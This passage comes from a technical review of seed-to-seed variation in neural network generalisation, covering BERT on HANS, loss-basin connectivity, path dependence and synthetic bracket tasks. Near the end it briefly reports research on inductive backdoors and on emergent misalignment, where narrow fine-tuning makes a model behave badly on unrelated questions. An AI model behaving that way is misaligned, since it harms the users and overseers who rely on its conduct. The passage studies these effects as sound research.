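A more sceptical view is that variation between runs is mostly measurement noise. Jordan (2023) makes the best case for this in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*. He trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, changing only the seed. Some runs scored more than a percentage point higher than others on the test set. Jordan then split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points above average on the second, so a run's advantage on one set of images almost disappeared on another.

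This is because the networks' errors on different pictures are nearly independent. About 36% of the networks classified one picture correctly and 61% another, and 22% got both right, which is the share expected if the two results were independent. Jordan estimates the real variation in quality by taking the variance of the test accuracy and subtracting the variance that independent errors would produce. For fully trained networks, the standard deviation was 0.15 percentage points on the test set but an estimated 0.033 points on the underlying distribution.

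This result supports a premise of the argument about simplicity priors more than it challenges the argument. The argument depends on runs doing equally well on familiar data, and Jordan shows that their performance is even closer than test scores suggest. But he measures how accurate the networks are, and equally accurate networks can compute different functions. Two networks that each misclassify 5% of the pictures can misclassify different ones, and because their errors are independent, they often do.

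Noise of this kind can't produce the HANS results either. The variable category has 5,000 examples. If a run with 28% accuracy got each of them right or wrong independently, chance would move its score by about 0.6 points, but the actual standard deviation was 12 points.

Jordan names two exceptions to his finding. The first is unstable fine-tuning. He fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on a small paraphrase task, and the real standard deviation was 0.21 points for the base model and 2.08 for the large one. The second is a shift between training and test data. For networks trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, the real standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photos and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of objects, about 57 times the variance. Jordan leaves the reason open.

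Still, a quarter of a point is tiny next to the range on HANS. Sketches differ from photos in many ways at once, and the effects of the different rules a network has learned may partly cancel out in its total score. HANS tests a single choice between two rules thousands of times. Tests like this make large differences between seeds easiest to find, so the HANS figures shouldn't be taken as typical of unfamiliar data.

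### Counterexamples in the training data

MNLI is also not perfectly ambiguous. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen counted 2,158 training pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A network can classify those correctly with a second shortcut that links negation to contradiction. That leaves 128 pairs, about one in 3,000 of the training set, as evidence against the heuristic.

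They are few, but they matter a lot under a steep prior. Suppose a network uses both shortcuts and hedges as well as it can, giving "entailment" a probability of about 94% whenever all the words overlap. In the scoring scheme of Marty and colleagues, correcting its predictions for these pairs takes about 710 bits. A rule that used grammar correctly would need almost none, if the labels are right. At a = 1, the heuristic can compete only if it is about 710 bits shorter, given everything BERT learned in pretraining. Runs would divide between the two rules only if the totals matched to within a few bits, a remarkable coincidence in a data set that nobody had balanced. The estimate is rough, since some labels are wrong and real networks mix rules, but halving it wouldn't make the coincidence much more plausible.

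A better defense of a sharp prior is that the runs hadn't finished learning. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, found that longer fine-tuning improved accuracy on HANS. They cite earlier work that traced the improvement to the few HANS-like pairs in MNLI, which networks learn late. Without those pairs, longer fine-tuning didn't help. McCoy, Min and Linzen stopped after three passes through the training data, so they may have tested 100 networks at different stages of the same learning process. Differences in learning speed wouldn't count against a prior that describes where training ends up.

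Other results support part of this reply. Using ten seeds, Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on HANS fluctuated throughout training while accuracy on MNLI rose smoothly, so a run's final HANS score depends partly on when training stops. The score also depends on the training program. Bhargava and colleagues found that BERT's base model averaged 54% on all of HANS with one program and 69% with another, although its MNLI accuracy was nearly the same.

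But if the runs were converging on one rule, the spread between them should shrink as the average improves. The standard deviation was 4 points in the 16 runs that averaged 69%, and 0.8 points in the three runs that averaged 54%. Three runs give a poor estimate of spread, and Bhargava and colleagues suspect that different batch sizes also contributed to the difference. So the comparison doesn't refute the idea that training was unfinished, but it shows no sign of convergence.

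### What 405 extra examples do

If the spread comes from a shortage of decisive examples, adding some should remove it. Min and colleagues swapped the subject and object in sentences from MNLI and added the results to the training set as non-entailed pairs. With 405 of these pairs, about 0.1% of the training set, accuracy on HANS's swapped sentences rose from 19% to 100%. This is an average over 15 runs, so accuracy can hardly have varied between seeds. With 101 pairs, the average was 53%. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84% throughout.

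Accuracy also improved on constructions that the new examples didn't contain. With 1,215 extra pairs, it rose from 33% to 83% on relative clauses and from 41% to 89% on prepositional phrases. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already represented much of the relevant grammar after pretraining, but that MNLI did little to encourage its use. If so, the grammatical rule has a short description given the pretrained weights.

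The results for passives were different. Accuracy on non-entailed passives reached only 13% with the largest set, and accuracy on entailed passives (such as "The guard was thanked by the poet", which entails "The poet thanked the guard") dropped from 100% to 67%. Both results would fit if the models had learned a cruder rule, that a hypothesis is false if it reverses the order of the nouns. But that rule doesn't explain why accuracy also rose on the relative clauses and conjunctions in HANS, where the false hypothesis keeps the nouns in their original order. The models seem to have learned some grammar from the extra examples, along with a new shortcut.

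A conditional simplicity prior could account for this pattern. If BERT represents passives poorly, the correct rule would be complex relative to its representations, and none of the 100 runs would learn it. On swapped sentences the correct rule would be simple, and some runs would learn it while others would not. This explanation is reasonable but post hoc, because nobody had measured how well BERT represents each construction and used the measurements to predict which scores would vary.

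### Repeating the pretraining as well

McCoy, Min and Linzen guessed that repeating the pretraining would add to the variation. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues made it possible to check this in *The MultiBERTs* (2021). They pretrained BERT 25 times with different initial weights and data orders, then fine-tuned each model five times on MNLI.

They then compared the answers of pairs of fine-tuned models. The figures below give the share of examples on which two models agreed.

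| Test | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS, non-entailed examples only | 88.3% | 81.9% |

Most runs answer "entailment" to most of these HANS examples, which alone would produce much of the 82% agreement. In the 100 runs of McCoy, Min and Linzen, average accuracy over the three non-entailed categories was about 15%. Two models that each got a random 15% of the examples right would agree on 74% of them.

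Sellam and colleagues emphasise that the pretraining seed matters more on HANS, where changing it lowers agreement by 6.4 points, than on MNLI, where the drop is 3.5 points. In relative terms, however, disagreement rises by about 55% on both tests, from 11.7% to 18.1% on HANS and from 6.4% to 9.9% on MNLI. Pretraining thus seems to add variation in proportion to the variation already there. The effect on accuracy is easier to see on HANS, where accuracy varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed.

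D'Amour and colleagues used a larger version of BERT, with five pretraining seeds and 20 fine-tuning runs for each. Accuracy on MNLI again varied little, from 83.4% to 84.4%, and it barely predicted accuracy on HANS (a rank correlation of 0.07). We can estimate from their statistics that the pretraining seed accounts for about a sixth of the variance on HANS and the fine-tuning seed for the rest. On a test with spelling errors, the pretraining seed accounts for more than half of the variance. These shares are approximate because there were only five pretraining runs, but they confirm that both stages contribute.

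The strongest evidence against the near-tie defence is that runs that do well on one test don't reliably do well on others. D'Amour and colleagues ran the same 100 models on a dozen other stress tests, including tests of negation, antonyms and numerical reasoning. HANS scores had a rank correlation of about 0.2 or less with the scores on each of them. A single near-tie, say between "use shortcuts" and "understand the sentence", would have made the same runs do well on every test. Instead, the runs seem to differ on many separate questions, and the defence would need a near-tie for each. The same group found underspecified training in medical imaging, genomics and the prediction of kidney injury from hospital records. In a sentence-similarity task, 20 fine-tuned copies of one BERT model differed most systematically on gender stereotypes. Some treated "a man" and "a nurse" as a contradiction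 and others didn't.

This evidence is somewhat selected, since a test on which every run gives the same answer doesn't illustrate instability and is less likely to be reported. Zhou and colleagues did include several such tests. On a hard subset of SNLI, another inference data set, BERT's standard deviation across runs was 0.4 points. The share of all possible questions on which seeds disagree is therefore unknown and could be small.

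### Newer models

BERT is a small model from 2018. There is less direct evidence about today's far larger models, because few laboratories could afford to pretrain one even 25 times. Repeated runs of the newer Qwen models bear on how size changes the split.

Fine-tuning current models has produced other surprises. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* reports that models trained on a narrow set of old-fashioned bird names behave as if they were living in the 19th century. A narrow rule about birds fit the training data at least as well as a broad rule about the period. The post offers an explanation but notes that explaining a result afterwards is different from predicting how a model will generalise from a new data set. Without an independent measure of complexity, a simplicity prior can likewise explain this result afterwards but could not have predicted it.

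*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports the most extensive repetition so far, with 278 models pretrained from different seeds and then fine-tuned on one task. Their final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but their generalisation after fine-tuning varied by a factor of 7.2. Only 15 models reached the top two grades. Choosing models by pretraining loss hardly helped, since the tenth with the lowest loss contained just two of the 15. Accuracy on familiar examples of the fine-tuning task also predicted generalisation poorly.

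Each model's score was the best it reached at any point in fine-tuning, so the differences can't come from stopping some runs too early. Unfinished fine-tuning is therefore a less plausible explanation for this result than for the one from the 100 BERT runs, although the models might still have become more alike with longer pretraining.

The fine-tuning seed mattered much less. When seven of the pretrained models were each fine-tuned 14 times, both good and bad models kept their grades, and only models on the boundary between grades changed much from run to run. BERT may be such a boundary case on swapped sentences, where changing only the fine-tuning seed can move accuracy from 0% to 66%.

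For most of those seven models, fine-tuning behaved much as a sharp conditional prior predicts: the pretrained weights largely determined the outcome, and the seed made little difference. But the variation between pretraining runs still needs explaining. The 278 runs also shared a prior and a data set, yet they produced weights that led to very different generalisation. Pretraining loss measures only how well a model predicts text like its training text, so models with nearly equal losses can differ in what they have learned that is useful for a later task. A prior sharp enough to make nearly every pretraining run learn the same function would have mostly prevented such differences.

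## The loss surface between fine-tuned models

McCoy, Min and Linzen attributed the spread among their 100 BERT models to a loss surface with many equally attractive low points, but they did not examine the surface. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) examined it in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, using the released weights to find out whether the models lie in one valley or several, and whether models in different valleys follow different rules.

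### A straight line between two models

A network's weights are a long list of numbers, so one can mix two networks of the same design in any proportion:

θ(α) = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂

At α = 1 this gives the first network, at α = 0 the second, and at α = 0.5 their average. Every mixture is a working network with its own loss, and plotting the loss against α gives a cross-section of the surface between the two models. The barrier height is the most that the loss L rises above a straight line drawn between the two end values:

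BH(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of [L(θ(α)) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂)]

If there is no barrier, the models have "linear mode connectivity", and researchers usually say that they share a basin. But the barrier height can be zero even with a ridge between the models, provided the ridge is lower than the models themselves. Juneja and colleagues therefore introduced the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier height on any stretch of the line:

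CG(θ₁, θ₂) = max over γ and β of BH(θ(γ), θ(β))

Three made-up paths show the difference.

| α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Barrier height | Convexity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 |

On the last path, no mixture has a higher loss than the two models, so the barrier height is zero. But the loss rises from 0.30 to 0.48 between the two dips, which makes the convexity gap 0.18.

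There were good reasons to expect no barriers between fine-tuned models. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), straight low-loss paths commonly appear between models that share an early part of their training, or between two networks after the neurons of one are reordered to match the other. Fine-tuned copies of BERT fit the first case because they share all of their pretraining. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for combining models, gives the standard view that fine-tuning usually stays in the pretrained model's basin.

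### Two basins on the inference task

Juneja and colleagues mixed the weights of pairs of the 100 MNLI models in steps of one tenth and measured each mixture's loss on 512 ordinary MNLI examples. There was little or no loss barrier between two models that both did well on the lexical overlap part of HANS, or between two that both did badly. The loss rose between models from different groups. Clustering the models by convexity gap gave clusters of 88 and 12.

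The group repeated the analysis with 100 BERT models fine-tuned on QQP to spot duplicate questions and 48 fine-tuned on CoLA to judge whether sentences are grammatical. The OOD test for QQP was PAWS, which scrambles word order to change a question's meaning. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ID accuracy | 84.4% (0.2) | 83.9% (0.2) |
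| HANS lexical overlap, OOD accuracy | 30.1% (11.0) | 9.6% (3.3) |
| QQP, ID F1 score | 87.9 (0.1) | 87.2 (0.2) |
| PAWS, OOD F1 score | 43.6 (0.5) | 42.4 (0.4) |
| CoLA, ID correlation with the right answers | 0.601 (0.017) | 0.600 |
| CoLA, OOD correlation with the right answers | 0.537 (0.015) | 0.576 |

Even the better MNLI cluster scores well below chance on HANS, so neither basin corresponds to correct grammar. Juneja and colleagues think the basins correspond to two kinds of shortcut. Models in the larger basin tend to follow the constituent heuristic, which requires recognising phrases. Models in the smaller one rely on word overlap but do better where the constituent heuristic fails, which the group interprets as treating a sentence as an unordered bag of words. But a pure overlap rule would also fail on "If the poet slept, the guard left", so these models must also be using something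 else, perhaps single words such as "if".

The clusters also give another estimate of the effective gap between rules. Their 88/12 split implies a gap of 2.9 bits, with a 95% interval of about 2.0 to 3.7, whereas assigning runs to a rule by whether they scored above 50% gave nearly 5 bits. The estimate therefore depends on how one defines a rule. Basins don't fully define the rules either, because cluster membership accounts for only about 30% of the variance in HANS scores, as calculated from the means and standard deviations. Most of the remaining variance is within the larger basin.

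Membership was still a much better predictor than sharpness, a measure of how far the loss can rise within a tiny distance of a model's weights. Sharpness was a plausible predictor because researchers have long, though controversially, associated flat minima with good generalisation, and because random weights are more likely to land in a minimum that takes up more room. This result doesn't rule out a preference for large basins, however, because sharpness depends on the worst direction around a single point, not on the size of the whole basin.

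### Are the basins about rules or about quality?

The smaller clusters on MNLI and QQP also do slightly worse on familiar data, so Juneja and colleagues consider whether the basins simply separate good models from poor ones. For the MNLI models, they argue that the clusters overlap less on HANS than on ordinary examples. All 12 models in the smaller cluster are at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's mean on HANS, compared with 1.0 on MNLI. They add that models which avoid the constituent heuristic tend to do worse on MNLI, which suggests the clusters differ in how they use syntax, not just in quality.

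The averages are less favourable to this reading. The cluster means differ by 2.5 standard deviations of the larger cluster on MNLI and 1.9 on HANS. On QQP they differ by 7.0 on familiar questions and 2.4 on PAWS, where the raw difference is barely a point. The group accepts that PAWS may not capture what distinguishes the QQP basins. CoLA has the opposite pattern, with equal ID scores and a clear OOD difference, but its smaller "cluster" is a single model. On all three tasks, the same examples supplied both the ID scores and the convexity gaps, which could exaggerate the link between them. On MNLI at least, convexity gaps computed from the training loss also predicted HANS scores.

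Seed-to-seed variation is evidence against a sharp simplicity prior only if the learned rules fit the data equally well. If models in the smaller basin fit slightly worse, the runs that end there are evidence that training failed to leave a worse solution.

### Runs that stay in their basin

Juneja and colleagues tested whether more training could have moved those runs into the larger basin by measuring the convexity gaps between the QQP models at three stages of fine-tuning. Some models near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster, but models near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre. The group concludes that basins can trap a run, and that one could tell early in training which heuristic the final model will use.

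The test covered just three passes through the data, on the task where the OOD difference between clusters was smallest. The basins are also connected. The group easily found curved paths between heuristic and better-generalising MNLI models along which ID loss stayed nearly constant, and *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) reports similar "tunnels" between image networks trained from different seeds. But nothing in training pushes the weights along such a path, because each step moves them in a direction that reduces the loss, and the loss barely changes along the path.

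If runs do get stuck, the split between rules may not reflect the prior. Suppose the posterior gives one rule 99% and the other 1%, a gap of 6.6 bits. If 30% of runs enter the second rule's basin early and none leave, 30% of the finished models will follow that rule. Estimating the gap from this 70/30 split would give 1.2 bits, making a steep prior look shallow. A defender of the sharp prior could therefore accept the variation but reject the premise that training samples from the posterior.

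Trapping can make the distribution of finished models differ from the posterior, but it doesn't have to. The two would still match if early training sent runs into each basin in proportion to its posterior probability, even though no run ever changed basin.

### When a prior is enough

Trapping is a form of path dependence, which Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger analyse in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*. At the high extreme, the structures that a network learns first survive to the end, and at the low extreme later training replaces them. A sum over the states s that a run might be in early in training makes the distinction exact:

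P(f) = Σ P(s) × P(f | s)

P(f) is the share of finished runs that learn rule f, and P(f | s) is that share among runs that pass through early state s. With low path dependence, P(f | s) is the same for every early state, so only the properties of the finished rules matter. One could then compare two rules by counting, say, the circuit parts each needs. With high path dependence, P(f | s) differs between early states, so predicting the outcome means working out what the network learns first, then what it is likely to learn next given that, and so on to the end. In that case, the network may learn a complex rule that it can build from useful pieces instead of a simple one whose pieces are useless until they are all in place.

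The QQP result is evidence that a run's early state predicts its final rule, which supports path dependence in a way that counting the rules of finished runs can't. Hebbar and Hubinger list whether separate clusters exist and whether they are stable during training as two questions for experiments to settle. They leave open whether consistency over time and consistency between runs occur together, and they suspect that the answer varies with the task and the type of network.

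### Can later training erase an early difference?

In one case that Hebbar and Hubinger sketch, training looks path-dependent until a new component appears late and removes both of the structures that had distinguished the runs. They compare this to grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and then, much later, suddenly switches to a general rule. If fine-tuning usually ended this way, runs in the two BERT basins would eventually reach a common result.

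Experiments on image networks suggest that extra training time alone may not be enough. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied a network partway through training, slightly altered one copy, and trained both to the end on the same examples in the same order. Changing a single weight at the start reliably left a barrier between the finished copies. The same small changes had much less effect once 0.5% of training had passed. Reordering neurons didn't remove the barriers, so the copies probably differed in what they computed and not just in the order of their neurons. These networks settled into a basin very early and stayed there, although a barrier between two networks doesn't show that they follow different rules.

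Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, varied the size of the initial weights instead of the seed. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate, average test accuracy ranged from 58.6% to 85.0% depending on the initial size, although every setting fitted at least 99.5% of the training data. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes hardly changed this gap. Switching to Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight, reduced the gap from 26.5 points to 4.3, and a standard recipe with a higher learning rate and weight decay removed it.

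They conclude that forgetting depends on the accumulated effect of step sizes and regularisation, not on the number of passes over the data. For Adam, they propose measuring this effect by summing the learning rates over all steps. The sum is roughly 0.4 for the QQP fine-tuning and more than 50 for the Adam runs just described. This measure comes from small image networks and may not transfer to BERT, but it suggests that ordinary fine-tuning could be far too gentle to erase an early difference.

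A training process that erases the influence of its initial weights may give consistent results, but Das and colleagues point out that its bias is no longer simply that of the random network. Any preference for simple rules would then have to come partly from the optimiser and the regularisation, so the defender could rely less on measurements of untrained networks as a guide to it.

Evidence from pretraining partly supports the idea that runs eventually converge. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-word predictions of models trained from different seeds. The predictions became similar early on, then diverged sharply. In larger models they slowly became similar again, but in smaller ones they never did. Predictions converged more slowly and less reliably for rare words than for frequent ones,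 so models may agree last on unusual constructions, which are the most likely to distinguish two rules.

### How much pretraining a shared basin takes

*Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the amount of pretraining determines whether fine-tuned runs share a mechanism. Fine-tuned copies of BERT split into basins, while copies of RoBERTa, which has the same design but much longer pretraining, reportedly don't. The post suggests that long pretraining makes one set of features stand out as the most useful, so every fine-tuning run adopts it. Large language models are usually trained for only one pass over their data and stop well short of convergence, so the post predicts that fine-tuning them will be path-dependent, though less so for models trained on more data for their size.

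The evidence for the contrast is weaker than the post implies. Juneja and colleagues found that RoBERTa models formed no clear clusters and generalised better on HANS, but the barriers between them were about as large as those between BERT models. So the RoBERTa runs don't all share one basin, even though they don't divide into two groups as the BERT runs do.

Kwok and colleagues tested the claim more directly by fine-tuning one of the MultiBERTs from checkpoints taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. As before, they slightly altered one copy. On two inference tasks, the last checkpoint led to the largest barriers. Longer pretraining also made fine-tuning less stable in some tests of OLMo, a language model with about a billion weights, though it generally helped in their image networks. More pretraining therefore does not always bring runs into the same basin.

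The quality of what a model has learned may matter more than the quantity. The 278 models in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* all had the same amount of pretraining, on statements about distances and other relations between cities. Fine-tuning taught them to calculate angles between cities within one region, and the OOD test mixed cities from two regions. Training two poor models to copy a good model's internal representation of the cities raised their OOD accuracy after fine-tuning from about 7% to 28% and 27%. Training them to copy the good model's outputs had no such effect.

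Neither the initial weights nor the data order alone made a model good. The experimenters combined the initial weights of ten runs with one another's data orders. A run's original score did not predict how well its initial weights did with other data orders, or how well its data order did with other weights. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the starting point alone determines the outcome, and it better fits the step-by-step account of high path dependence.

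*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) gives an example closer to current practice. Language models that matched in instruction following, refusals and general ability after a first round of fine-tuning still diverged under identical further training, depending on the data they had seen at the end of pretraining. The effect appeared only when the safety data came at the end of pretraining, and it almost vanished when that final stretch was a tiny fraction of the earlier training. Because the models differed in their data as well as in chance events, the result shows that training history affects later learning but doesn't show that the seed does.

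### Basins in larger models

Recent work on larger models has tested parts of what Juneja and colleagues did, but not the whole comparison of repeated runs on data that fit more than one rule. The closest study on seed variation is *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), which taught 18 language models, with up to 27 billion weights, behaviours such as answering in French. Gröger and colleagues froze each model and trained only one vector per layer, which the model adds to its internal state whatever the input.

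Even the weakest mixture on a straight line between two add-ons trained from different seeds typically kept 100% of the behaviour. This held for pairs that pointed in quite different directions, whereas lines towards a random vector lost the behaviour. The result suggests that each behaviour has one connected region. But the training data specified the behaviour, so there was no second rule for a run to learn. A few vectors also have far less freedom to vary than a full set of weights.

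Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, mixed full sets of weights, but only between a pretrained model and its own fine-tuned version. Four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights showed no barrier. For Llama-3.2-1B, the loss rose by about 2.7 nats per token between the two versions, which cut the probability of the correct next token to about a fifteenth. The rise was 6.7 to 7.8 nats for versions of Qwen2.5 with long additional training on code or mathematics. The standard view that fine-tuning stays in the pretrained model's basin therefore holds for only some current models, and heavy further training seems to be one way a model can leave the basin.

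Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) also found that training length mattered, in *Are we Merging the Right Models?* They fine-tuned small Qwen 3.5 models on five different tasks, using low-rank adapters instead of updating all the weights. The barriers between the resulting models grew steadily with training, although they stayed below 0.35 even at five times the best length. Learning different tasks would push the models apart regardless of the seed, but the trend doesn't support the hope that longer fine-tuning brings models into the same basin.

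In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow data makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They changed the learning schedule to try to steer one fine-tuning run into a different minimum, where the model would fit the data equally well but behave better elsewhere. They found no strong example of such a minimum. Perhaps training on those data favours one solution, as we would expect under a sharp conditional prior, or perhaps changing the schedule was too weak an intervention to move the run out of its basin.

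## Training from scratch on data that fit two rules

The BERT experiments leave some doubt about whether the competing rules fit the training data equally well. MNLI contains pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic, and models in the smaller basin did slightly worse even on familiar sentences. Synthetic data can remove this doubt, because the program that generates it can leave out every example on which the two rules disagree, so that both fit perfectly. The experimenter also knows which answer each rule gives to any new input, because the rules are written down. The networks start from random weights, so knowledge of English doesn't affect which rule is simpler for them.

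### Early searches with recurrent networks

Several early studies of this kind used recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time and update an internal summary after each. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, trained 1,200 of them on an early version of the question-formation task. They compared six designs in two artificial languages, with 100 random initialisations for each combination. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) moved the first auxiliary almost every time, as expected under a sharp prior for the linear rule. The GRU with attention, a mechanism for looking back at individual words, mostly chose the main auxiliary, though its runs varied. Most runs of the LSTM with attention followed the linear rule, but one scored nearly 100% on the hierarchical rule. An effective gap of six or seven bits would produce about one such exception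 in 100 runs.

These scores cover only the first word of each question, and the full questions often contained other errors. GRUs with attention put the main auxiliary first but dropped the other auxiliary in 24% of their questions. In 21%, they put the main auxiliary first and dropped nothing. They moved the main auxiliary exactly as the hierarchical rule requires in only 3%.

McCoy and colleagues (2020) traced part of the difference between designs to counting. A network that counts words can track linear order. Counting is difficult for a GRU because it keeps its internal values between −1 and 1, while some of an LSTM's values can grow without limit. Bounding the LSTM's values raised its median OOD score from 5% to 43%, and removing the bound from the GRU lowered its median from 78% to 54%. So a design detail with no obvious connection to grammar changed which rule was easier to learn.

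Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018), in *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, trained 50 LSTMs to replace each symbol in a string with three symbols from a matching set. The training strings had five to ten symbols and no repeats. Every run scored above 99.7% on new strings of that kind, but scores on longer strings ranged from 0.15% to 97.6%. The run that did best on longer strings did worst on strings with repeated symbols. Across all runs the two scores had a correlation of −0.71, so the networks can't be ranked simply from good to bad. They had picked up different accidental features of the training data, although nobody wrote down the alternative rules they had learned.

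Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018) ran the largest search in *Memorize or generalize?*, training 50,000 LSTMs. Each network learned eight lookup tables that turn one three-bit string into another, along with the 64 tasks that apply two tables in succession. They left two of the eight possible inputs for each combined task out of training. Writing down the eight tables takes about 122 bits, since each is one of 40,320 permutations. Storing the training answers to the combined tasks separately would take roughly 900 bits more, while the rule "apply one table, then the other" adds very few. Yet accuracy on the left-out inputs averaged 19.6%, and only 0.75% of runs exceeded 90%.

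If training had a sharp prior over ordinary written programs, nearly every run should have learned the two-step rule. An even smaller LSTM got 96% of cases right when Liška and colleagues trained its internal states directly, so limited capacity doesn't explain the failure. The few successful networks seem to have treated each two-letter task name as an arbitrary label for a pair of tables. That takes 6 bits per name, or 384 bits in all, but the two-step rule is still more than 500 bits shorter than memorisation.

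Liška and colleagues then took one of the most successful initialisations and one of the least successful, and retrained each 1,000 times. The two sets of runs succeeded about equally often, so the order of tasks and weight updates seems to have determined the outcome.

### Counting brackets or checking their nesting

The bracket task of Li and colleagues has two rules that are easy to state exactly. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. The counting rule accepts the string if o(n) = c(n). The nesting rule also requires o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j, so that no bracket closes before it opens. The two rules disagree about the string)(():

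| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Difference | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The string has three brackets of each kind, so the counting rule accepts it. The nesting rule rejects it because the difference falls below zero at the third bracket.

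Half of the 200,000 training strings satisfied both rules, like (()()), and half satisfied neither, like (((()). The out-of-distribution (OOD) test used 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but improper nesting, a combination that never appeared in training. By convention, the nesting answer counts as correct, so a network that follows the counting rule scores 0%.

Li and colleagues trained 270 Transformers with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer and three strengths of weight decay. They ran each combination of settings with 15 combinations of seeds. All the networks reached at least 99% ID accuracy, but their OOD scores varied widely:

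| Layers | Networks | Exactly 0% (counting) | In between | At least 90% (close to nesting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 61 | 29 | 0 |
| Two | 90 | 0 | 75 | 15 |
| Three | 90 | 5 | 72 | 13 |
| Total | 270 | 66 | 176 | 28 |

Since both rules fit every training string, unequal fit can't explain the gaps of more than 90 points between some seeds.

The distribution of scores has two peaks, near 0% and 90%, which fits Li and colleagues' conclusion that networks follow one rule or another, not a continuous mixture. But many networks fall between the peaks. Of the three-layer networks, 20 scored below 10%, 13 scored at least 90%, and the other 57 were in between. Only three of the 270 networks gave the nesting answer to every OOD string.

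The nesting rule also rejects every OOD string, so a network could get a perfect score on this test by rejecting anything unusual, without checking the nesting. This is a real possibility, because the networks tended to reject the OOD strings at the start of training. Li and colleagues think this happened because the rejected training strings were much more varied than the accepted ones.

### Rules between counting and nesting

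One group of intermediate scores comes from the 18 one-layer networks, all trained without weight decay, that classified OOD strings by the first bracket alone. They accepted strings that began with an opening bracket, so they scored about 55%, the share of OOD strings that begin with a closing bracket.

Li and colleagues attribute this to a circuit left over from early training, which the networks suppress only on familiar strings. Several one-layer networks that ended up counting had earlier scored the same 55%. Weight decay, which tends to remove unused structure, eliminated the heuristic from the finished networks.

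However, a single rule that accepts a string if the totals match and the first bracket is an opening one would produce the same answers without any suppression. Every accepted training string satisfies both conditions, and every rejected one has totals that don't match. On OOD strings the totals always match, so only the first bracket affects the answer. The networks may therefore be applying this one rule to all strings. It is slightly longer than the counting rule and much shorter than the nesting rule.

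The same construction yields many other rules, because a network could require matching totals and then check that o(j) ≥ c(j) at any subset of positions. Checking none gives the counting rule, checking the first gives the first-bracket rule, and checking all gives the nesting rule. All these rules fit the training data perfectly, and most would produce intermediate OOD scores. Nobody has tested whether the deeper networks learned such partial checks, but the "two-rule" task allows far more than two rules, so the effective-gap formula doesn't apply directly to these networks.

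### Attention heads that track nesting

To find out what the networks computed on familiar strings, Li and colleagues examined their attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that set how much weight each earlier symbol gets. The networks classify a string at its end marker, so the group looked at where each head attended from that marker. Some heads separated violations, the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, from the other positions. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position.

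Among the 180 two- and three-layer networks, 96% of those with a hierarchical head on in-distribution strings scored above 50% out of distribution, and 68% of those that scored above 50% had such a head. No one-layer network had one. This makes it less likely that the high scores came only from rejecting unusual strings. The runs also already differed internally on familiar data, so the out-of-distribution split isn't just the result of nearly identical networks classifying close cases differently.

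Part of this predictive power comes from the training settings, since deeper networks have both more hierarchical heads and higher scores. Li and colleagues measured how often each predictor ranked a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen non-nesting one. When they split the networks at random, the settings alone did this 95% of the time and the heads 85%. For a held-out combination of depth and weight decay, the settings fell to 54%, about chance, while the heads still reached 73%.

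A network can have a hierarchical head without using it to check nesting. Some heads always gave violations more attention, and disabling attention in those networks lowered their OOD accuracy, as expected. A more common type switched its attention between violations and other positions depending on whether the whole string ended with too many closing brackets. Disabling attention in networks with these heads usually raised OOD accuracy, so the heads had been interfering with the nesting rule. ID accuracy fell by only 0.6% on average.

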